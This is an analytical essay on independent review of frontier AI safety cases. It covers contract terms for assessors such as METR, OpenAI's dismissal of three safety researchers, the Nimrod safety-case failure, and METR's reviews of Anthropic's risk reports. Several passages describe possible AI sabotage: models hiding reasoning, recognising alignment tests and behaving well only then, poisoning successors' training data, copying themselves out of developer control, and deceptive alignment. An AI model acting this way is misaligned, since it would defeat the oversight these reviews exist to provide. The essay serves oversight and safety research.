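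On 14 October METR proposed terms of its own. Developers would allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and let assessors disclose any redactions and limits on their access. For experiments on unreleased models, METR wanted access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying the same questions. Anthropic's announcement the next day came fairly close to these terms. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its November post that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.

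A developer can also influence a report it cannot veto. METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack began as a two-day visit and grew to six days over three visits. OpenAI provided a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the researchers had pointed out gaps. OpenAI also redacted private information from the report, and the researchers revised the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's comments.

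METR and Redwood stood by their findings and said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they acknowledged that concern about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had shaped how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. An assessor has reason for this concern whenever developers can refuse the next investigation, however well the contract protects the assessor's right to publish.

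### OpenAI's dismissal of three employees

The three people OpenAI dismissed in October, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, all worked on safety. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on the company's response.

The three gave different accounts of what OpenAI had told them. Korbak said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said that talking to METR was his job. He believed he was really fired for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing its intellectual property. Wang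 said the company had cited her access to an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

OpenAI said the three fired employees had broken its rules more than once, and that their misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A research leader wrote in an internal memo that the company does not fire people for raising concerns, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). METR declined to comment.

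The public evidence is not enough to tell who is right. OpenAI has not published details of the breaches, and the former employees may not know everything the company found. Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut ties with METR, but OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR the following month. Korbak, however, called the pledge of employee-like access an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI was quietly abandoning.

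Clear rules would help the remaining staff, whatever the reasons for the dismissals. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that the three urged the company to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI's later agreement with Apollo partly does this, since employees on the approved list know that they may speak. But it does little to help someone who has noticed a problem and is not on the list.

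### Clauses that an agreement needs

No standard contract for embedded assessment exists yet. The arrangements so far suggest what one should cover.

A purpose clause names the claims, models and period under review, and limits what the assessor may do with the information. It should also leave the assessor free to pursue and report unexpected findings. In the API example, an assessor hired to check the biological red line might discover that the monitoring assistant had been switched off for a week, which would undermine another part of the safety case.

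The confidentiality clause should specify how the assessor protects what it learns. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes restricting most logins to approved devices and letting researchers see transcripts only from models they are authorised to access. Even so, METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026, in which attackers stole a key to public models and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but a contract should require the assessor to tell the developer promptly about any such breach.

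The contract should list the permitted grounds for redaction and define each one narrowly. A clause that covers all "confidential information" in effect lets the developer withhold any evidence it chooses. If the two sides disagree about a redaction, a neutral expert could read the passage and decide. METR's right to object in public requires less effort, but it works only if the developer minds the criticism.

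Developers need time to correct errors and spot dangerous details, but without a deadline they could delay a report until customers had moved on to a newer model. A contract might give the developer 14 days to comment, after which the assessor could publish with only the disputed passages removed. Reviews already take a while, and METR's reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, for example, appeared on 20 October and 5 November.

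Readers also need to know what the developer withheld from the published report and what it withheld from the assessor, since the two can differ greatly. In its updated review of part of Anthropic's February risk report, METR wrote that Anthropic had not asked it to comment on any specific redactions. But that part relied heavily on private evidence that a count of redactions would have missed, including internal tests and a survey of how staff used the models. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work and did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

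In an emergency, publication may be too slow or too dangerous. The contract should let the assessor tell a named government body, such as CAISI, without the developer's consent if the assessor finds that someone has stolen a model's weights, or that a model has escaped the developer's control, and the developer does nothing. A short list of qualifying events would reassure developers that the assessor will not report every disagreement. Assessors should not rely on California's whistleblower protections instead, because the developer does not employ them and the law may not cover them.

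Employees need a written promise that they will not lose their jobs for answering an assessor's questions honestly, and a way to speak in private. Apollo's attestation rule makes privacy harder to guarantee, because Apollo has to reveal what someone said when it asks OpenAI to confirm a statement. If few people on the approved list knew about the matter, OpenAI could guess who it was. It is safer for the assessor to treat the conversation as a lead and look for a document or log that proves the same thing.

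Finally, assessors should disclose their financial interests, other clients and any job offers from the developer. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* explains that evaluators should be independent of the developer, for example by owning no shares in it and receiving no funding from it. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Declining suggests independence, but readers of Goodfire's findings should still know about the offer.

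Assessors' work for rival developers is harder to regulate. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a rule against serving two developers at once would force it to choose between them if the rule applied to whole organisations. Since few organisations can do this work, it would be better to apply the rule to individual assessors and keep the teams separate.

### Who chooses and pays the assessor

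METR does not accept payment for risk assessments and raised funding commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, but it still depends on developers for access to their models and records. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". A company can pressure an unpaid assessor by hinting that it will invite someone else next time.

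Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking, where regulators station permanent inspectors in the largest banks. METR's staff have similar access, but Anthropic invited them, whereas bank inspectors answer to the regulator and the bank can neither choose nor remove them.

An experiment with environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that how auditors are chosen and paid makes a large difference. Factories there normally hired and paid their own auditors. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, who published their results in 2013, assigned auditors to some factories at random and paid them from a central fund. They also had other inspectors recheck a sample of the readings, and later paid auditors more for accuracy. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely than those working under the usual system to report falsely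 that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the experiment does not show how much random assignment alone would achieve.

Random assignment would be harder in frontier AI. A reading of chimney smoke can be checked by measuring again, but two assessors may reasonably disagree about whether a safety argument is convincing. The pool of qualified assessors is also small, and a developer has good reason to refuse one whose staff have just worked with a rival's secrets. A public body could choose the assessor, let the developer object for stated reasons, and pay the fee from a levy on the industry. Developers would then have less opportunity to choose a lenient assessor.

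Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, has proposed an international authority, inspired by drug regulation, to which companies would submit evidence of a model's benefits and harms before marketing it. Libnanews' *AI* notes that no such institution exists. Under this proposal, companies would no longer choose their reviewer. But to cover models used internally, the authority would also need access during training.

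Until governments set up such a system, developers could at least make it harder for themselves to drop an inconvenient assessor. An American public company that changes its financial auditor must announce the change and disclose certain recent disagreements with the former auditor, which then states publicly whether it agrees with the company's account. AI developers could promise the same in their contracts, and investors, customers and governments could ask for an explanation whenever an assessor left.

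## How an assessor reviews a safety case

An assessor with good access still has to decide whether the developer's argument holds. Frontier AI has no standard procedure for this. The Frontier Model Forum calls the task a "holistic review", which follows the whole chain of reasoning from the evidence to the conclusion. In its experience, such reviews work best when the assessor has enough time and can discuss problems with the developer along the way. A thorough review of the API example would go roughly as follows.

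### Scope and premises

The assessor first establishes which decision the safety case is meant to support. In the example, the developer wants to offer one version of its model to anyone with a free account. An argument for doing that does not justify publishing the weights or letting employees use the model with fewer restrictions. The assessor also needs to know who will read the verdict and whether those readers can still delay the release.

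Buhl and colleagues argue that when developers choose their own objective, reviewers should assess that choice too. The limit in the example covers only events that kill at least 1,000 people, so a cyberattack that killed 200 people and destroyed billions of dollars' worth of equipment would not count. The assessor can still review the case against this limit, but should point out that the limit leaves smaller disasters unaddressed.

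The assessor then restates the argument as a list of premises and asks the developer to confirm it. For the API example, the list might be:

1. The developer has identified every important way in which the model could contribute to a catastrophe.
2. While the model stays below the red line for a given danger, the probability that it causes that kind of catastrophe is less than 10^-7 a year.
3. The model scored below every red line in the tests.
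4. A determined user could not get the same model above a red line.
5. Better prompts, better scaffolding and the permitted extra training will not lift the model above a red line within a year.
6. Users can reach the model only through the developer's servers.

The conclusion is that the total probability of a catastrophe stays below 10^-7 a year. The original sketch does not explicitly state the premises about determined users and access to the weights.

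### Missing hazards and gaps in the logic

Safety engineers define a hazard as a potential source of harm, and a hazardous event as one that can cause harm. Feakins and colleagues explain that risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. In the API example, the model's knowledge of pathogens is a hazard, and a user making a pathogen with the model's help is a hazardous event.

To find hazards the developer has missed, the assessor should write an independent list before reading the developer's. People who start from someone else's list tend to check its entries instead of thinking of new ones. The red lines in the example cover only dangerous skills, but an ordinary malfunction could also harm hospitals that relied on the model. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that inability arguments do not yet handle this kind of risk well. The assessor should also ask for the hazard log, a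 record of each known hazard and what the developer has done about it, and look for unresolved entries.

The assessor next checks whether the premises imply the conclusion, by assuming that every premise is true and looking for a way the conclusion could still be false. Suppose the developer has red lines for biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The second premise allows each danger a probability of almost 10^-7 a year, so the total could approach 3 × 10^-7, three times the limit. To repair the argument, the developer could give each danger a share of the limit, but the developer would then have to justify stricter red lines.

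Sometimes a safety case does not explain how its evidence supports its claims. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published template for a safety case on cyberattacks because it places evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel attack, without an argument to connect them.

### Evidence and repeated tests

The assessor then traces each premise to its evidence and asks whether the evidence is relevant and strong enough.

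| Premise | Evidence offered | What the assessor checks |
|---|---|---|
| The list of dangers is complete | Risk identification report with outside verification | Whether the outsiders searched for missing dangers or only confirmed the listed ones |
| The red lines are low enough | Record of expert consultation | Whether the experts chose the lines or approved ones the developer had already drawn |
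| The model scored below the lines | Test report and script | Whether the testers used the version due for release |
| A determined user could not do much better | Red-teamers' report | How much time, skill and computing power the red-teamers had |
| The model will stay below the lines for a year | Forecast of later improvements | How accurate earlier forecasts by the same method were |
| Users cannot obtain the weights | None in the sketch | Whether the developer can supply evidence of its security |

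A test can also measure the wrong skill. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model hunts for hidden pieces of text in deliberately insecure software. Reviewers have to ask whether success shows that the model can attack real systems or only that it can solve puzzles. They also check the test's difficulty, because a very hard test may miss a dangerous skill and a very easy one may give no useful warning.

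Repeating every test would take too long, so assessors usually choose results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. Suppose the red line is a score of 50 per cent and the model answered 46 of 100 questions correctly. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 36 to 56 per cent, so the true score could be above the line. With 1,000 similar questions and the same score, the interval would narrow to about 43 to 49 per cent, which is below the line. The assessor should then give the model more attempts or better tools, because extra questions cannot reveal a skill that the testers' method fails to draw out.

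### Counter-evidence

So far, the assessor has worked mostly with material the developer selected. To look for counter-evidence, the assessor assumes the conclusion is false and asks where signs of this would appear. They might be in tests the developer ran but left out of the safety case, in the logs of the monitoring assistant, or in warnings from staff. Safety engineers use the term "defeater" for a reason that would undermine a claim.

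The Frontier Model Forum lists four common flaws in safety arguments:

- treating the absence of evidence as evidence of absence;
- using favourable results and dismissing contrary ones;
- arguing in a circle from assumptions that nobody has tested;
- overestimating how limited attackers are, when simple techniques might get past the safeguards.

In the API example, the developer would make the first mistake if its red-teamers failed to extract a dangerous answer in two weeks and it concluded that nobody could. The assessor could check that conclusion by hiring a biologist to work on the same problem for longer.

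An assessor needs more than documents for this search. The Forum points out that documents describe how a company intended its safeguards to work, which may differ from how the safeguards perform under stress.

### The remaining doubt

By this stage the assessor will have found some premises more convincing than others. An invented example shows how withheld evidence affects the whole argument. Suppose the case depends on three claims, all of which must be true:

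- The red lines are low enough.
- The model scored below them.
- A determined user could not do much better than the testers.

An assessor who has seen all the evidence has 0.95 confidence in each of the three claims, so the probability that all three are true is at least 0.95 + 0.95 + 0.95 − 2 = 0.85.

Each of the three claims has a 0.05 chance of being false. In the worst case, no two are ever false together, and the chance that at least one is false is the sum, 0.15. The chance that all three are true is therefore at least 0.85, however the claims are related.

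Suppose the developer redacts the elicitation record, and the assessor's confidence in the claim about determined users drops to 0.50. The guaranteed minimum falls to 0.95 + 0.95 + 0.50 − 2 = 0.40. The assessor's confidence in the whole argument cannot exceed 0.50, however strong the other evidence is, because an argument cannot be more probable than its weakest necessary claim.

Multiplying the three figures gives about 0.86 before the redaction and 0.45 after it. This is correct only if the claims are independent. In a safety case they often aren't, since the same team may have set the red lines, run the tests and judged what attackers could do. The guaranteed minimum doesn't assume independence, but it becomes useless in a long argument, falling to zero with 20 necessary claims at 0.95 each.

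Even 0.85 confidence in a safety case's argument is low when the risk limit is 10^-7 a year. If the argument had a 15 per cent chance of being wrong, and the yearly risk if it was wrong were one in a thousand, that possibility alone would contribute 1.5 × 10^-4 a year, or 1,500 times the limit. If the argument fails, the developer has not shown the model to be safe, though the model may not be dangerous. Still, a reviewer should not take a calculated risk of 10^-7 to mean that the argument's chance of being wrong is just as small.

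Such numbers are hard to justify. Nobody has a record of past AI safety cases that shows how often claims rated at 0.95 turned out to be true. An assessor may also choose 0.50 to mean "I don't know", which is different from having evidence that the claim is as likely to be true as false. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, published by NASA, found little evidence that any proposed method of calculating confidence gives trustworthy results in practice. Proponents of these methods usually offer an example with a plausible answer instead of a controlled experiment or a historical study. These calculations are more useful for finding the claims that matter most than for setting a pass mark.

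### The verdict and when to reopen it

The verdict should state what the assessor accepts, what remains uncertain and which evidence the assessor never saw. "Not enough evidence to decide" has to be a possible verdict, particularly after a large redaction. In the API example, a favourable verdict might support offering the model for 12 months under these validity conditions:

- The developer offers only the version the assessor examined, apart from additional training that uses no more than 10 per cent of the original computing power, or 10^25 operations.
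- The model gets no new tools beyond those the testers tried.
- Nobody finds a technique that improves the model by more than the forecast allowed.
- The weights remain secure.

The monitoring assistant is not among the conditions, because an inability argument does not rely on it. The assessor doesn't accept the remaining risk on anyone's behalf. Feakins and colleagues explain that in safety engineering this decision belongs to a "risk owner", who must either accept the risk or spend more on reducing it. In Britain the usual test is whether the risk is "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets the owner stop when further improvements would cost grossly more than they are worth. A developer could meet the limit in the API example and still fail this test by leaving out a cheap safeguard.

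Buhl and colleagues recommend updating a safety case at regular intervals, and also after events such as a new jailbreak or a significant improvement to the model. The assessor can use the list of premises to decide how much of the review to repeat. If the developer gave the model a tool for searching biology databases, the assessor would have to reassess what a determined user could achieve, but probably wouldn't need to review the red lines again. A new jailbreak would require an immediate review if the safety case depended on the model's refusals, but it would not affect an inability argument if the testers had already removed those refusals.

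### What a compliance review checks

Somebody has to check that the developer keeps to the validity conditions, and this work resembles a compliance review. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes compliance reviews from adequacy reviews, which ask whether a company's framework and its implementation are enough to control the risks. A safety-case review is narrower, covering a single system in a stated setting, but it has to reach a conclusion about safety.

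| | Compliance review | Safety-case review |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Did the company do what it promised? | Is this system safe enough for this use? |
| Standard | The company's safety framework | A safety objective, such as a maximum yearly probability of harm |
| Main skill needed | Auditing procedures and controls | Judging arguments about AI and the relevant dangers |
| What a good result leaves open | Whether the promises were enough | Whether the developer will keep to the validity conditions |

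Homewood and colleagues compare several kinds of firm that could conduct a compliance review. The Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) have experience with risk management, compliance work and sensitive information, but know little about frontier AI. Evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research know frontier AI but have less of that experience. Security auditors, consultants, law firms and specialist AI auditors each have shortcomings too. Homewood and colleagues suggest combining an accounting firm with an evaluation firm or other experts. One of them worked for METR, so the comparison is not entirely disinterested, but they rate evaluation firms low on compliance experience.

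The reviewers could use four types of information. Structural information, such as organisation charts and board minutes, shows how the company intends to govern itself. Procedural information, such as internal reports and approval emails, shows whether the company has put its policies into practice. Operational information comes from interviews and observation, and shows how people really work. Technical information comes from logs, evaluation results and the reviewers' own tests. Each type adds confidence, but also cost and some risk of leaks.

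The simplest way to assess compliance is to grade each commitment in the framework directly, though vague commitments leave the grade open to interpretation. Reviewers can instead translate the commitments into controls, which are specific measures they can mark as present or absent. They can also grade the maturity of each of the company's processes on a five-level scale. The target is often level three, which means the process is fully defined and staff follow it consistently.

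In the least demanding review that Homewood and colleagues describe, the reviewers use only structural information and grade the framework as written. The company publicly acknowledges the review but need not publish the result or delay anything if the reviewers find a breach. A company could truthfully announce such a review even if the reviewers had never spoken to the people who test its models.

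### Passing with an unsafe system

Homewood and colleagues give a sample checklist for the objective that a safety case should remain accurate after release. It has five controls:

- two named people who monitor the safety case;
- a procedure for referring incidents to an engineer on call;
- a system for sorting feedback from users;
- a review of the threats every quarter;
- a meeting about the safety case after each release.

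Suppose the developer in the API example has all five. A compliance reviewer interviews the two monitors, reads the meeting minutes and marks every control as present. But the developer set its biological red line at the level of an experienced virologist working alone. The model is below that line but can still guide a beginner through most of the steps towards a weapon. The company has kept every promise, but its staff are updating an argument that was wrong from the start. A safety-case reviewer should find the mistake when checking whether the red line is low enough.

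Conversely, a developer that skipped a quarterly review would fail that control even if its model had no dangerous skills.

Compliance reviews work better in fields with well-tested standards. The computer scientist John Rushby argues in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* that the committees that develop a standard in effect construct a general safety argument for a whole class of systems, although they rarely write it down. A company that follows the standard can rely on that argument. In frontier AI, each developer writes its own framework, which may have no such argument behind it.

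### Leveson's criticism

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, doubts that letting companies argue for their own safety works at all. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011), she opposed adopting the method for American regulation. She summarised her reasons in *NYTimes*, a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers. She argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, and that reviewers who follow their argument suffer from the same confirmation bias. She added that most of the published safety cases she had seen were incorrect, and that the method requires an impractical level of expertise from regulators.

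Leveson prefers fixed rules based on past experience. In February 2014 she wrote that following a required process is not subject to confirmation bias, because the company does not choose which information to give the regulator. Hobbs shares part of her concern, and in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (2015) cites research showing that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a safety case free of this bias.

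A related complaint is that safety cases produce paperwork instead of safety. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a "Paperwork Culture" in which employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments that a system is safe and little time making it safe. Its example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. The Ministry of Defence signed off its safety case although it was unfinished.

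### The Nimrod safety case

Haddon-Cave (2017), whose official inquiry produced *The Nimrod Review* (2009), recalled in a speech to the nuclear industry that the fire on the Nimrod aircraft began when fuel leaked onto hot pipes. A Ministry of Defence team and the manufacturer, BAE Systems, wrote the aircraft's safety case between 2001 and 2005, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

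The safety case listed the fire hazard around the hot pipes as number H73. But BAE Systems had not assessed it properly and left it "Open" and "Unclassified", according to the inquiry's findings in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the ministry and QinetiQ the misleading impression that it had completed the work. That November, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought the rupture should have been a "wake up call".

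The people meant to check the safety case did not make up for these failings. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* quotes Haddon-Cave's regret that the ministry and QinetiQ "did not ask some intelligent questions". The officer who signed off the case had not checked it carefully, according to *Normalisation of deviance* in the London Review of Books. Haddon-Cave called the safety case "virtually worthless as a safety tool", as quoted in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025).

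QinetiQ's involvement made the process look independent, but an independent adviser is little help if it relies on what the manufacturer tells it at a meeting. Basic checks could have exposed the problem: a reviewer who traced H73 to its evidence would have found no proper assessment, and one who looked for counter-evidence would have asked about the ruptured duct. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reports that Haddon-Cave's list of common faults in safety cases also includes audits that examine how a company produced the case but not the case itself. A compliance review of an AI developer could easily make the same mistake.

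The disaster supports Leveson's warning about bias, but it is weaker evidence for her alternative. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* dates the design flaws to 1969, 1979 and 1989. Safety cases became compulsory for British military aircraft only in 2002, so the earlier arrangements had missed the same flaws for decades. Britain kept safety cases but strengthened oversight. In December 2009 the defence secretary told MPs about a new military aviation authority and changes to how airworthiness was managed, according to UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009).

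### The replies

Defenders of safety cases doubt that fixed rules avoid the bias. Peter Ladkin of the University of Bielefeld asked in the same *NYTimes* thread why the engineers who certify civil aircraft don't suffer from it as badly. A contributor to a related thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, reported that some companies present the same material under both systems, and had seen no systematic bias in how assessors handled it. These are personal observations rather than measurements. Leveson is probably right that a compulsory test leaves a company less room to select evidence, but someone first has to choose the right test.

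Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who study safety assurance at the University of York, reject some of the criticisms, such as the idea that companies write safety cases only at the end of development. But they accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern. Leveson's alternative is also hard to apply to frontier AI, because regulators have little past experience on which to base fixed rules.

Ibrahim Habli also co-wrote the 2026 paper by Feakins and colleagues, which argues that much recent work on AI safety cases uses the term without following enough of the method. This work often begins with a finished model and treats it as safe because tests found no serious problem. The paper contrasts this with aviation, where engineers test aircraft but the argument for safety rests mainly on decisions they made throughout the design. A safety case written only to justify a release risks becoming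 what safety engineers call "paper safety", an exercise that confirms a decision already made.

In a sound safety case, the developer identifies hazards early, removes those it can, and reduces the risk from the others. It records the remaining risk and keeps the argument up to date until it retires the system. Feakins and colleagues illustrate this with an argument about two hazardous events. One is deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals, and the other is a model helping with weapons of mass destruction. For each, they argue separately about measures during development, at release and afterwards. Their evidence comes from published research rather than one real model, so the example shows how to organise an argument, but not that any system is safe.

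Above all, an assessor should ask about decisions the developer made before the tests. In the API example, the developer trained its model on web text, which probably included dangerous biology. The assessor should ask whether the developer considered removing that material and, if not, why not. The assessor cannot learn this from a low score on the final test. The developer's answer also shows whether it used the safety case to make the model safer or wrote it afterwards to defend the release.

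The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt makes a different objection. He thinks that safety cases make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case consists largely of evidence about risks, gathered throughout development. This is a fair answer for cases written that way, but the objection still applies if a company decides on the conclusion first.

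Buhl and colleagues suggest that outsiders write a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, to reduce confirmation bias. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence rejected risk cases, and that the people who devised them meant them to replace safety cases. The ministry's decision is therefore weak evidence against using both together. An outsider whose job is to prove the system dangerous has a reason to look for unfinished hazard entries and missing tests, although a decision-maker would still have to judge which side had the better argument.

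## What outside reviews have found

METR has published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025, and these come closest to independent reviews of a safety case. METR agreed each time that the risk was low. But it found one of the arguments inadequate, and in November 2026 it thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed a threshold the company believed they had not reached.

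### The pilot report on sabotage

Anthropic wrote its first risk report as practice for reports that its policy might later require. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the models the company had deployed by the summer of 2025, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They concluded there was a very low but not negligible risk that the models would act on their own, against Anthropic's intentions, in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe.

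The argument had three main claims: Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations. Anthropic then considered nine routes to catastrophe, such as a model poisoning its successors' training data or copying itself out of the company's control.

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, a draft of an internal review, samples from its alignment tests, and its evidence that Opus 4 had not crossed an internal threshold for autonomy. METR also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions it expected the report's argument to depend on, and asked the company to confirm them. METR published the checklist but could not publish the answers. It then asked further questions in writing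 and in interviews, such as how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report.

For each claim, METR judged whether the evidence was adequate, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR itself agreed with it. It graded its objections as minor, significant or critical, with critical meaning likely to affect the main conclusion. An earlier draft of the review had 17 minor and 6 significant objections. The published review has 9 minor, 3 significant and no critical objections. Some of the remaining objections are new, so the drop in the totals understates how many of the original ones Anthropic resolved.

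METR mainly disagreed with the claim about hidden reasoning. It thought Opus 4 could in theory pursue a bad goal through "instinctual" reasoning that it never wrote out, which Anthropic's tests might have missed. METR considered this unlikely, given experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities, so the objection only slightly reduced its confidence in the conclusion.

The redactions covered details of training, data filtering, differences between models and internal research. METR found them justified on balance. The only two that affected its assessment were an estimate of how much more effective computing power Anthropic had used for Opus 4 than for an earlier model, and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR relied on the redacted information when it agreed that the conclusion also applied to Opus 4.1. At METR's suggestion, the public report mentions that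 Anthropic had shared this information, so readers know which private evidence METR relied on.

### The report on Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's next sabotage report, dated 11 February 2026, covered a more capable model and eight routes to a catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it had more serious doubts about the argument. It made two major objections:

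- Opus 4.6 might have recognised the alignment tests and behaved well because of that. Anthropic had not analysed this possibility in depth.
- The report had little evidence of what the model could not do. It relied mainly on a small survey of Anthropic's employees, which METR did not trust to reveal a dangerous new skill.

Anthropic claimed that its alignment assessment had found no sign of dangerous, coherent goals, and METR agreed. Anthropic also claimed that the model was very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from the assessment, but METR's verdict on that claim was "Uncertain". If the second claim is false, finding no sign of such goals is much less reassuring.

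Anthropic labelled four of its five redactions as intellectual property and one as public safety. METR accepted all five, but found that one of the redactions labelled as intellectual property contained commercially sensitive information that was not intellectual property. It also thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little harm. The redacted passages did not greatly affect METR's conclusions.

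Anthropic had used an automated scan to look for training tasks that rewarded a model for seeking power. METR at first considered the published information about this scan a significant weakness. In response to METR's questions, Anthropic privately shared more results and admitted that the scan had failed on 4 per cent of the training environments. Staff had done a basic check of those environments and found nothing more worrying than in the rest. METR then downgraded the weakness to minor.

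Other private information weakened Anthropic's argument. The company had argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to have dangerous goals because it was similar to its predecessor. After learning how the training had changed and considering its own uncertain measurements, METR no longer thought the earlier model's behaviour provided strong reassurance.

In another case, Anthropic privately told METR that there were methodological problems with a test of whether the model could carry out a hidden task unnoticed, and that the model's true score was probably lower than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that skill but slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

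Anthropic sent METR a revised report on 3 March, and METR reviewed it separately. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to update the public version with similar content. The report therefore changed during Anthropic's exchange with METR, although the dates alone don't show which changes METR prompted.

### An inadequate argument for a conclusion METR accepted

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report also argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. In a review published on 8 May, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

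METR objected to Anthropic's use of an internal staff survey, which had a small sample, coarse questions and possibly misleading framing. Earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as negative. And METR thought Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

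METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), in its updated version, agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but found the company's argument inadequate. METR accepted the conclusion because its own tests since the original report suggested that the model could not do the work, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. Anthropic could therefore truthfully say that an outside reviewer agreed with its conclusion, but readers who saw only that statement would not know that the reviewer had rejected its argument.

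### The August report on misalignment

Anthropic's second risk report under its current policy appeared on 14 August 2026 and covered February to July. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report, the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also lists limitations of its argument, including that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, a concern METR had raised about Opus 4.6.

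In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that section for METR. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. They could judge whether the argument made sense, but they did not have the wider access that Anthropic gave METR under the agreement it announced that October. A heading in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* says that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

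Anthropic could have vetoed this review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing. METR changed none of its conclusions while Anthropic reviewed the text.

### Eleven weeks on automated research

METR investigated the August report's section on automated research far more thoroughly. Anthropic's policy sets an early warning threshold for AI speeding up AI research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that reaching it requires both that the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work, and that AI is a plausible cause of the speed-up. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (Rodriguez) reports that by the time Anthropic reaches this threshold, it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. The company said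 in August that it did not believe its models had reached the threshold, and it invited METR to examine that claim.

METR spent 11 weeks on the review. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of what it saw, which included test scores for unreleased models, records of training efficiency and computing power, staff surveys, and internal documents on research done by AI. METR also conducted about 15 interviews, which excluded some particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

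METR estimated that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on a combined index of benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. According to Rodriguez, METR's best guess was that about 80 per cent of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI.

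On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it "plausible" that those models had crossed the early warning threshold. A stronger conclusion would have been hard to justify, because METR's range for the speed-up extends well below and well above a factor of two, and its estimate is for October, three months after the July date.

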